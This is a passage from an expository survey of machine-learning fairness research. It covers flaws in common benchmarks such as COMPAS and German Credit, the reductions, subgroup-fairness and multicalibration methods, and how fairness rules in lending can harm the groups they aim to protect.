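ProPublica's arrest records ended in March 2016, so it could follow defendants for two years only if they were screened with COMPAS by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people screened later who had not been rearrested, but it kept those who had. Barenstein found 998 such people in the two-year file, which made the number of reoffenders 44% too high.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
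|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate, all defendants | 45% | 36% |
| Base rate, black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| PPV, black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, white defendants | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates. The correction does slightly more damage to Northpointe's defence, which relied on the two groups having similar PPVs. Both PPVs were lower than Northpointe had thought, and the gap between them was about six percentage points instead of four. Northpointe had used the same file in its reply and missed the error.

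Dropping 998 people fixes this mistake, but Bao and colleagues describe other problems that editing the file can't fix. Uneven policing can distort both the past arrests that programs use to make predictions and the new arrests they are meant to predict. They quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who thought three past arrests were a bad sign in a white man but weak evidence about a black man, because police there arrested black men "all the time for trivial things". Courts also keep some defendants in jail, where they have little chance to commit the crimes that programs are supposed to predict.

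A program can have equal error rates on these records but unequal error rates on actual crimes, as with the biased managers' ratings discussed earlier. Researchers can estimate how much bias it would take to change a result, but they can't measure the bias directly because nobody has a complete record of who committed crimes.

Some researchers also misunderstood what the predictions meant. One of Bao's co-authors had reviewed several submissions to leading conferences that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome, apparently because the data labels it "positive". A method can do well on the plot despite this mistake. Bao and colleagues therefore advised researchers not to use criminal justice data as a generic test for new methods, and recommended well-designed simulations instead.

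### German Credit and Communities and Crime

The most embarrassing flaw is in German Credit, which many papers used to compare men and women even though the data doesn't reliably show borrowers' sex. One column combines sex and marital status, and single men share a code with women who are or have been married, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *South German Credit* (2019). The original documentation wrongly assigned each code to only one sex. It also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the bank's borrowers appeared to be German.

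The sample also includes only people who received loans. Its creators deliberately included a much higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, so 300 of the 1,000 are bad.

A thousand loans is a small sample for comparing groups. Suppose a researcher reserves 300 loans for testing, 210 of them are good, and 70 of the good ones belong to the smaller group. If the program approves 80% of those 70, the margin of error on the group's true positive rate is about nine percentage points either way. A lead of two or three points over a rival method could easily be due to chance.

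Communities and Crime combines data from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. Its creators left out communities, many of them in the Midwest, that had faulty counts of rape. The police survey covered large departments and only a sample of smaller ones, so most of the police information is missing for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities. As with COMPAS, the crime figures depend on what people report and what the police record.

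### Different versions of the same dataset

Two papers that name the same dataset may have used different data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers published up to 2021. For half of the prediction experiments, the papers did not fully explain which features the program used, and for 16% they did not give enough information to identify the outcome. Source code was available for only 39% of the 280 uses.

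Researchers also simplified the racial groups. ProPublica's file has six racial categories, including Asian and Native American. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race in the COMPAS data, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six. Only two groups remained in 53 of the papers. This is convenient for definitions that compare two groups, but researchers who intended to protect minorities often ignored the smallest ones.

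None of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues examined recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no paper used these as protected attributes. The most popular income task uses wealth as the prediction target, which makes it hard to study unfairness towards poor people.

To see whether data preparation affects results, Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used Bank Marketing, a dataset about phone calls selling savings products for a Portuguese bank. The papers had prepared it in seven different ways. Some treated age as the protected attribute, others marital status or occupation, and those that used age divided people into young and old at different ages. Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each version and ranked them twice, once by predictive performance and once by how close they came to equalized odds.

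They then compared the rankings across versions, using a measure that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is around 0 when they are unrelated. The measure averaged 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness. In one pair of versions, the second-fairest model became the second least fair. Methods designed for fairness were unstable too. Some of this instability is expected, since fairness to older people and fairness to married people are different goals. But readers who see only the dataset's name can't tell which goal a ranking refers to.

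### Which results the flaws affect

Rankings of methods are especially fragile. If a 2017 paper reported that its method beat three rivals on Adult, it showed only that the method did better with that income threshold, data preparation and random split. The method might still be better in general, but success on two or three of these datasets is weak evidence for that. Estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer are just as fragile, because the loss varied with both the income threshold and the state. Claims to have equalised results for men and women on German Credit are weaker still, because the dataset did not identify which borrowers were women.

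The theorems don't depend on the data. Chouldechova's equation, for example, works equally well with ProPublica's figures and the corrected ones. With a false negative rate of 28% for black defendants, it gives

ProPublica's file: 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72 ≈ 0.44

corrected file: 0.43/0.57 × 0.45/0.55 × 0.72 ≈ 0.44.

The actual false positive rate is 45% in both files because the base rate and the PPV both fall, and their effects on it cancel out. The small difference comes from rounding. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still applies, because the corrected base rates for black and white defendants, 43% and 30%, are about as far apart as before.

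Bad data can still mislead someone who applies a theorem. A proof that a program will remain fair on new cases usually assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones. Ding and colleagues' results for different states show how easily that assumption can fail, even within one country and with the same survey questions.

### Replacing the old benchmarks

Simson and colleagues also checked papers from 2023 and found that data practices had largely stayed the same, except that many researchers had quickly adopted the folktables datasets. These are larger and much better documented, and they let researchers test a method in many places instead of one. But they cover only the United States, and most of the tasks are still not decisions that anyone makes about people. Predicting a long commute is useful for testing an algorithm, but researchers can learn little from it about what would happen if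 a bank or a court used that algorithm.

Papers have tended to add the new datasets without dropping the old ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit have problems and adds three tasks from the newer census data. It still runs experiments on all three old datasets, using the corrected version of German Credit, and explains that "we felt the need to include them" because they are the field's de facto benchmark.

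## How did ICML 2018 papers build fairness into training and extend it to many groups?

Hardt and colleagues' 2016 correction adjusts a program after training and compares a few named groups. At ICML 2018, one paper showed how to train almost any kind of classifier under a fairness condition, and two others extended fairness to huge numbers of overlapping groups, such as older women on low incomes. One of these two equalised acceptance or error rates across the groups, while the other required calibration in every group.

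### Training under a fairness condition

Before 2018, building fairness into training usually required a method designed for one type of classifier. Adjusting a classifier after training worked with any type, but the developer had to know each person's group when making a decision and might miss the most accurate fair classifier. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues avoided these problems in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). They had presented an early version at the 2017 FAT/ML workshop.

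A reduction solves a new problem by turning it into one that existing software can already solve. Here, the existing problem is ordinary training in which some mistakes cost more than others. Agarwal and colleagues start with a set of possible classifiers, such as all small decision trees. A randomised classifier Q picks one of them by chance each time it makes a decision. The goal is to

minimise error(Q), subject to gap_k(Q) ≤ c_k for every constraint k.

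For demographic parity, the gap is the difference between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. Each group has two constraints, one against accepting too many of its members and one against accepting too few, and c_k is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. Equalized odds works the same way, with separate constraints for people who do and don't have the outcome. Calibration doesn't fit this form because it concerns the people who receive a given prediction, and which people those are depends on the classifier.

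The next step combines the error and the constraints in a single formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λ_k × (gap_k(Q) − c_k).

Each λ_k is a weight, zero or higher, on one constraint. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses Q to make L as small as possible, and the other chooses the weights to make L as large as possible, with a total weight of at most B. They play many rounds:

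1. The weights player keeps a running total of how far each constraint has been from its limit, and sets each weight in proportion to e raised to a multiple of that total. The weight on a constraint therefore grows quickly if the classifiers keep violating it. This rule is called exponentiated gradient.
2. The other player trains the classifier that makes L smallest for the current weights.
3. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing their average choice. The final Q picks at random from all the classifiers trained along the way.

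Step 2 needs only ordinary training, because the weights translate into costs for individual examples. Under demographic parity, accepting someone from group a costs an extra

δ_a = λ_a/p_a − (the sum of λ over all groups),

where p_a is the group's share of the population, and λ_a is the weight against accepting too many of its members minus the weight against accepting too few. Consider the lender from the first section, which approves 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2. The groups are the same size, so their extra costs are equal and opposite. If they are 0.2 and −0.2, the costs are:

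| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | What the training data asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 0.2 | 1 | Approve, with weight 0.8 |
| Group 1, would default | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse, with weight 1.2 |
| Group 2, would repay | −0.2 | 1 | Approve, with weight 1.2 |
| Group 2, would default | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse, with weight 0.8 |

These costs are too small to change any decisions. An applicant from Group 2 with a 0.3 chance of repaying has an expected cost of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 if approved and 0.3 if refused. The two are equal when the extra cost reaches −0.4. When it falls just below that, training produces a classifier that approves everyone in Group 2. Group 2 then has the higher approval rate, so the weights move back.

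The average converges even though the individual classifiers don't. The lender eventually uses the original classifier two-thirds of the time and, for the other third, the one that approves everyone in Group 2. Both groups then have an approval rate of 60%. This causes eight extra errors per 200 applicants, compared with 12 if the lender had equalised the rates by refusing people in Group 1.

Agarwal and colleagues also offered a version without randomness, which tries a range of extra penalties and keeps the best single classifier. That version can fail to remove a gap, as it would for this lender, and it becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

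### The guarantee, the experiments and Fairlearn

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the final classifier's error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair randomised classifier, plus sampling error. The gaps exceed the developer's limits by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, plus sampling error. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has roughly ten times the sampling error.

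The guarantee is loose, so the experiments are a better guide to how well the method works. For demographic parity, the game ends within 16B² log(2m + 1)/ν² rounds, where m is the number of groups. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this bound is about 26 million training runs, after which the theorem still allows a gap of ten percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on Adult, COMPAS, bar exam results for American law students, and Dutch census data used to predict who had a prestigious job. It matched or beat the alternatives on all four, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The 2016 correction removed the gaps almost completely but sometimes made more errors. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing often left a large gap.

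Later comparisons were less favourable to the reductions method. In Cruz and Hardt's much larger experiment, adjusting the thresholds of an accurate model matched or beat every other method. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports that building fairness into training can give higher accuracy, but usually can't reduce the gaps between groups as far as adjusting a finished model can. Both comparisons came from researchers who had developed methods for adjusting finished models, but together they make it unlikely that the reductions method is better in general.

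Its convenience has lasted better. Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, a free Python library. As *BiMi Sheets* (2025) explains, Fairlearn can wrap any learning program that has the standard commands "fit" and "predict". The program needs no information about the fairness condition or people's groups, so a developer can keep using a familiar tool.

### The objection to hiding people's groups

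The reductions method uses each person's group membership during training, but the finished classifier doesn't need it. This is attractive where the law forbids decisions based on race or sex. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017, accepted at NeurIPS 2018), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argued that such methods can be worse than using the protected attribute openly.

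Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring had depended only on experience, and men averaged 11 years of it compared with five for women. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then applied an existing method meant to equalise men's and women's hiring rates without using sex as an input. The method nearly achieved this, but by favouring long hair. Some short-haired women with over 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men gained jobs. Accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

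A second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated prejudice by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The fairness method then turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections. Five of those students were women whom the program treated like men because of their other features.

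If you have to accept a certain share of each group, you make the fewest mistakes by setting a separate threshold for each group and accepting the people most likely to succeed. A classifier that can't see the group has to guess it from other features, so it may pass over a strong candidate for a weaker one from the same group. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a classifier can never be more accurate than separate thresholds with the same acceptance rates. If the other features fully reveal the group, the classifier can reproduce the separate thresholds exactly, and hiding the group has no effect.

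On four of five public datasets, separate thresholds brought the groups' acceptance rates closer together than the other approach did at the same accuracy. On the fifth, both approaches reached approximate parity.

I find this convincing as a criticism of hiding the attribute, though the proof assumes that the decision maker knows people's true probabilities. It doesn't apply to the game that Agarwal and colleagues designed, because the classifier can use the protected attribute as a feature, as it did in their experiments. Where the law forbids this, a developer who wants equal rates may have to rely on substitutes like hair length, and should at least check who is worse off as a result.

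### Fairness gerrymandering

Suppose half of a population is blue and half is green, each colour is half men and half women, and a rule accepts only blue men and green women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both colours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule satisfies demographic parity by colour and by sex, but blue women and green men have no chance. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. The problem can also arise unintentionally, when a training program has to equalise rates for a few groups and the easiest way to do so is to treat some combinations badly.

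Checking every combination is an obvious remedy, but 20 yes-or-no attributes already produce more than a million. Nor can a definition protect every conceivable group. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore ask the developer to choose a family of groups that simple rules can describe, such as combinations of attributes or everyone above some cut-off on a weighted sum of them. A classifier satisfies their version of demographic parity if, for every group g in the family,

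(share of people in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

For the blue men, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The definition for false positive rates is similar, but the weight is the share of people who are in the group and don't have the outcome.

The definition uses this weighting because nobody can measure rates reliably in tiny groups. But the weighting also gives small groups much less protection, even though the definition is meant to help people whom the usual categories overlook. If γ is 0.005, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population can have any acceptance rate without violating the condition.

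### Why finding an unfair group is hard

A developer doesn't need much data to check a large family of groups. The required sample size depends on the complexity of the rules describing the groups, and it grows slowly even when the number of groups grows quickly. The difficulty is computing time, because there are too many groups to check one by one.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair group is equivalent to a well-known learning problem, predicting the classifier's decisions better than chance. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people. If some group has an unusual acceptance rate, knowing who belongs to it helps to predict the decisions. In the example, guessing that the classifier accepts blue men and nobody else is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than chance, either the group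 it picks out or the rest of the population has an unusual acceptance rate.

An auditor must therefore find a rule in the family that predicts the decisions slightly better than chance, even if none predicts them well. Computer scientists call this weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always do it in a reasonable time, even for simple families such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

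This result concerns the worst case, and programmers routinely train useful classifiers on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence also holds for each dataset separately, so if an ordinary learning method can predict the decisions in a particular dataset, it can also audit them.

Kearns and colleagues used this idea to extend Agarwal and colleagues' game. Keeping a weight for every group would take too long, so an Auditor identifies the group with the worst violation, and a Learner trains a new classifier with a penalty for the violations found so far. Both players rely on an oracle, a subroutine assumed to find the best rule for any given set of costs.

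One version of the game provably finishes in a number of rounds that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. But for a dataset of 1,994 records, an error tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula still gives about 66 billion rounds, each with many calls to the oracle.

For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues therefore used fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. This takes only one oracle call per player per round. Fictitious play is guaranteed to reach a solution eventually, but there is no useful limit on how long it takes. They also had to replace the perfect oracles with linear regression, so even that guarantee no longer strictly applied.

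### What the subgroup experiments found

The first test used Communities and Crime, with 18 protected attributes, most of them about race. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so always predicting "no" would be wrong 30% of the time. The game stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. It produced classifiers ranging from one with 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with about 21% error and no unfairness that the Auditor could find.

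Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, then asked whether subgroups needed separate protection or whether equalising false positive rates for the usual groups would protect them too. They compared their algorithm with the reductions method on Communities and Crime, Adult, a law school dataset and a small dataset about students' grades.

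On three of the four datasets, classifiers that were fair to the usual groups were considerably less fair to subgroups than those from the subgroup algorithm. On the law school data, they were almost as fair to subgroups. The number of protected attributes doesn't explain the difference, since Adult had fewer than the law school data and still showed a large gap. Gerrymandering is therefore a real problem, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a dataset has it.

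Partial improvements in fairness often added little error. On the Communities and Crime dataset, raising the error from 12% to 16% reduced the worst violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a group with a weight of 10% in the definition, this means shrinking a gap of 26 percentage points to less than five.

The algorithm was less reliable on other data. On Adult, it had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, although some of the classifiers it produced were still useful. Kearns and colleagues also measured everything on the training data, and their versions of Adult and the student dataset had only 2,021 and 396 records, so results could be worse on new cases.

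Linear regression might also miss the worst-treated groups when used as the auditor. To check, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes in Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and examined 400 possible groups directly. The worst violation fell from 0.028 to less than 0.0028 after 1,301 rounds. This is reassuring for two attributes, but nobody could repeat the check for all 18.

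### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently proposed a similar extension of calibration, which ICML published as *Multicalibration*. Ordinary calibration allows a predictor to ignore differences within a group, for example by giving all 100 people in Group 2 their base rate, 0.5, as a score. The extension was meant to rule this out.

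A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, among members with a prediction of v, the average true probability is within α of v. The definition allows up to a fraction α of the group to be left out. A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a family of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the family. As in the work on gerrymandering, the family contains groups that simple computations can pick out, such as combinations of four attributes or the branches of a small decision tree. The groups don't have to involve race, sex or any other protected attribute.

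The algorithm is similar to boosting, a technique that builds a good predictor out of many small corrections:

1. Start by predicting 0.5 for everyone.
2. Look for a group in the family, and a prediction level within it, where the average outcome differs noticeably from the prediction.
3. Shift those people's predictions by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in Group 2 have had the same job for five years, and that 32 of them would repay. The algorithm raises the predictions for all 40 from 0.5 to 0.8. The other 60 still have predictions of 0.5, but only 18 of them would repay, so the next correction lowers theirs to 0.3.

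The process has to end because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If the estimates are exact, shifting n people's predictions by d reduces the total squared distance by n × d². The two corrections above reduce it by 40 × 0.3² = 3.6 and 60 × 0.2² = 2.4. The distance can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections has a limit. This limit is proportional to 1/(α⁴s), where s is the smallest group's share of the population, and does not depend on the number of groups.

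Finding the next group to correct can still be slow, because checking groups one at a time takes time proportional to the size of the family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a faster general method would again require weak agnostic learning. The algorithm can also overfit because it chooses each question based on earlier answers from the same data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues solved this by adding noise to the answers, using techniques from privacy research.

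Unlike most fairness conditions, multicalibration hardly conflicts with accuracy. A developer can make any predictor multicalibrated while increasing its average squared error by less than 6α. If the process changes the predictions a lot, they become more accurate.

However, multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues thought this was often right. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetics company shouldn't lower its risk estimates for Ashkenazi Jews to make error rates match, but it should look carefully for differences in risk within both populations. They accepted that multicalibration can't correct unfairness already in the data, and that past discrimination may sometimes justify preferential treatment.

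### Multicalibration by 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found many uses for multicalibration that have little to do with fairness. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes extensions to outcomes other than yes or no, to national health surveys, and to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event. A multicalibrated predictor can also remain reliable when the population changes, because it is already accurate on many subgroups. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) adds applications in online learning and computational complexity. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests whether a developer can measure and correct multicalibration with only weak labels, which give incomplete information about the true outcomes.

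Companies were slower to adopt multicalibration. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, gave three reasons: users had to list the groups themselves, the algorithms were too slow for large datasets, and the algorithms sometimes made predictions worse.

MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It adds the original model's prediction as another feature, then trains a set of small decision trees to find where that prediction is wrong. It repeats this with the corrected predictions until results on held-out data stop improving. Tax and colleagues compared it with the 2018 algorithm on 11 datasets. For groups that users had named in advance, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 54%, and the 2018 algorithm by 36%. For a much larger set of unnamed groups, MCGrad reduced it by 56%, and the 2018 algorithm by 1%. With 1,000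 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, and the 2018 algorithm took about 5,000.

Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which make over a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models, it beat a standard calibration method on 24. Tax and colleagues presented this mainly as evidence of business value, and noted that some users want better predictions overall without having any particular group in mind.

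*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* cites experiments in which ordinary calibration methods, which ignore groups, produced better multicalibration on some tasks than setting aside part of the data for a separate correction. Developers should therefore try ordinary calibration first.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Reductions | Subgroup fairness | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
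| Guarantee | Nearly equal rates across a few named groups, with close to the lowest possible error | Nearly equal rates across a very large family of groups, with less protection for small ones | Predictions that are right on average, at each level, in every sufficiently large group in the family |
| Assumed oracle | Finds the best classifier for any set of costs | Finds the best classifier and the worst-treated group | None if there is time to check every group, otherwise a weak agnostic learner |
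| Cost | Some accuracy, many training runs and decisions that depend partly on chance | The same, and usually more accuracy | Almost no accuracy, but error rates can remain unequal |

In practice, developers replace the oracles with ordinary learning programs, which can fail. Failures are easiest to notice with the reductions method, because anyone with new data can calculate the rates for a few named groups. With subgroup fairness, a weak auditor may miss the worst-treated group, which makes the classifier look fairer than it is. A multicalibration algorithm can miss groups too, but the corrections it makes still improve the predictions.

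Multicalibration is therefore the safest of the three to try, but it can't satisfy someone who thinks unequal error rates are unjust, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem means that calibrated scores can rarely avoid them. One solution is to separate prediction from decision. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that a developer with good probability estimates can meet various fairness conditions afterwards by adjusting the decision thresholds, setting just one number per group, even when the groups overlap.

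## Can a fair decision rule harm the group it is meant to protect?

It can. A lender that must approve the same share of every group may lend to people who will probably default, and a default can leave them worse off than a refusal. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which shared that year's ICML best-paper award. The definitions in earlier sections judge decisions when they are made, but Liu and colleagues asked what happens to the applicants next. Around the same time, other researchers studied services, police forces and employers whose decisions affect the data they later learn from.

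### One round of lending

In Liu and colleagues' model, each applicant has a credit score that determines p, their chance of repaying a loan. If a default costs the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on applicants with p = 0.8. A lender that only wants profit approves everyone above that point.

Loans also change borrowers' scores. Liu and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so

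expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A borrower's expected score change is zero when p, the chance of repaying, is 2/3. Someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and someone with a 0.5 chance loses 37.5. People the lender refuses keep the same score on average. The change in a group's mean score is the sum of the borrowers' expected changes divided by the size of the whole group, including people without loans.

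Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 people, 20 with each of five chances of repaying, and the lender starts with the safest.

| Share of the group with loans | Riskiest borrower's chance of repaying | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | +4.5 |
| 80% | 0.3 | −12.0 |
| 100% | 0.1 | −37.5 |

The outcome curve, as Liu and colleagues call it, plots the last column against the first. It starts at zero, rises while the lender is still reaching people who gain on average, falls once the lender reaches people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, and eventually drops below zero.

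A lender that only wants profit stops at 20%, which raises the mean score by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues use that policy as the benchmark for all others:

- A policy causes relative improvement if the group's mean score changes by more than it would under the benchmark. Here, that means lending to between 20% and 44% of the group.
- It causes relative harm if the change is less than under the benchmark. Here, that means lending to less than 20% or more than 44%.
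- It causes active harm if the mean score falls, which happens here when the lender approves more than about 65%.

Liu and colleagues proved that a lender that only maximizes profit never causes active harm, as long as it needs a higher chance of repayment to make money than borrowers need to benefit on average. This condition is plausible for ordinary loans, because a default can cost the lender the whole sum while repayment earns only interest. It may not hold for a lender with very high charges. If a default cost no more than a repaid loan earned, the lender would break even at a repayment probability of 0.5 and would make money from some people whose scores fall on average.

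### When the fairness rules help and when they harm

The effect of a fairness rule also depends on the lender's other customers. Suppose that in a more advantaged group, 70% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 30% have a 0.3 chance. Without a rule, the lender approves 70% of this group and 20% of the disadvantaged group. With a rule, the lender picks the most profitable policy that complies, and its choice depends on the relative sizes of the groups. The table shows the results for the disadvantaged group.

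| Group's share of all applicants | Approval rate under demographic parity | Change in mean score | Approval rate under equality of opportunity | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | +12.0 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 22% | 60% | +4.5 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 15% | 70% | −3.8 | 60% | +4.5 |
| 5% | 70% | −3.8 | 66% | −0.3 |

In the first row, both rules raise the group's mean score as much as possible. In the third row, the disadvantaged group is small, so under demographic parity the lender prefers making some bad loans to that group over rejecting good customers in the larger one. It approves 70% of each group, including people with only a 0.3 chance of repaying, and the disadvantaged group's mean score falls. In the last row, even equality of opportunity causes slight active harm.

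Liu and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Under fairly mild conditions, each rule causes relative improvement for some range of group sizes, and each can cause active harm when the disadvantaged group is small enough. Neither rule is always better, but equality of opportunity is safer when three conditions hold: the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one group's are all lower by the same amount, the chance of repaying rises steadily with the score, and lending to the above-average half of the disadvantaged group would raise its mean score. Equality of opportunity then helps whenever demographic parity does, and sometimes helps when demographic parity does active harm.

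Equality of opportunity can also harm a group by reducing lending to it, whereas demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower approval rate. Suppose 40% of a small group have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.1 chance. The lender approves only that 40%, which includes 86% of those who would repay. In a larger group, half the people have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.6 chance. The lender approves only the first half, which includes 60% of those who would repay. Equality of opportunity requires these two percentages, the true positive rates, to be equal, and the cheapest way to achieve this is to cut the small group's approval rate from 40% to 28%, even though it was already the lower of the two. Liu and colleagues attributed this result to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

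The case for a fairness rule in lending is stronger when there is reason to think that measurement error makes scores understate a disadvantaged group's ability to repay. A lender who relies on such scores lends too little to that group, so a rule that increases lending has more room to help before it does harm.

A lender could also enforce a rule partially, by accepting a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups. Its lending rates then fall between the profit-maximising ones and the equal ones. In the third row of the table, a moderate penalty could bring the disadvantaged group's lending rate close to the one that benefits the group most, although full demographic parity raises it past that point.

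Liu and colleagues suggested a more direct approach, in which a lender that wants to help decides how much profit to give up and then raises the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as that allows. In the example, the lender would approve 40% of the group if it could afford to, regardless of how many other applicants it approved. But someone has to predict how loans affect borrowers. The fairness rules can be applied without that prediction, but the lender then can't know whether it is helping.

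### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on the credit scores from the equality-of-opportunity paper. They included only black and white borrowers and treated the population as 18% black and 82% white. They kept the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150.

When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of black borrowers. Equality of opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects to each other, and neither lowered the mean score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even. It became so cautious that none of the policies lowered the mean score, and fairness rules had more scope to help.

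The simulation shows that demographic parity could cause harm with realistic score distributions, but it is weak evidence that demographic parity would do so. Liu and colleagues chose the gains and losses themselves, and they kept the earlier paper's broad definition of default. A simulation based on defaults on individual new loans would probably show less harm from extra lending. A credit score is also an incomplete measure of welfare. Someone who borrows to repair a car and keeps their job may be better off even if they later miss payments.

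### Users who leave

Liu and colleagues assume that the lender knows each applicant's group. Companies that run speech recognisers or phone keyboards often don't know which groups their users belong to, and dissatisfied users can leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when such a company keeps retraining its program on the users who remain.

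Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how badly the program does on each example, so it tends to favour larger groups. If members of a badly served minority leave, the next round of training has fewer examples from them, and the service can get worse for those who stay. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

Suppose 1,000 new people from each group join every round, and the share of each group's users who stay is one minus the group's error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 30% error rate at about 3,300. The second group then supplies a quarter of the training data, even though equal numbers from both groups joined.

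A decision rule can also come to favor one group even when the groups start out equal. For example, if a program must choose one number when half its users want −1 and the other half want 1, zero is equally good for both halves. But if a few users who want −1 leave by chance, the number with the smallest average distance from what users want becomes 1. Hashimoto and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a classifier with two groups of equal size. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

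Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss on the actual data, the developer minimises the worst average loss on any reweighted version of the data that isn't too different from the original. If every group makes up at least a share α of users, one of those versions consists entirely of the worst-served group. The developer can therefore limit that group's loss without knowing who is in it:

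loss of any group ≤ worst average loss within a distance of (1/α − 1)².

The distance is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The developer has to allow a distance of 16 to protect groups that make up at least 20% of users, and 81 to protect groups that make up at least 10%.

In practice, the developer chooses a cut-off η and trains the program to minimise the average of

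max(loss − η, 0)².

With a cut-off of 1, examples with losses of 1, 2 and 4 contribute 0, 1 and 9 to the training objective. The people the program serves worst therefore influence training mostly, and those it already serves well have little effect.

Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share of users falls below α. A company would struggle to check this condition because it depends on how readily users leave. In the classifier simulation, though, the method kept accuracy at about 80%.

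The hardest examples may be data errors or attempts to sabotage the program rather than members of a disadvantaged group, and the method would concentrate on those too. Hashimoto and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the ones who have faced discrimination.

They tested the method with an autocomplete program that suggested the next word of a tweet. Their 366,361 training tweets came from two groups, whose dialects they called African-American English and Standard-American English. For each of five mixtures of the two, they trained one program with ordinary training and one with the robust method. Then 1,000 paid online workers each used one of the ten programs to retype ten tweets in one dialect, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

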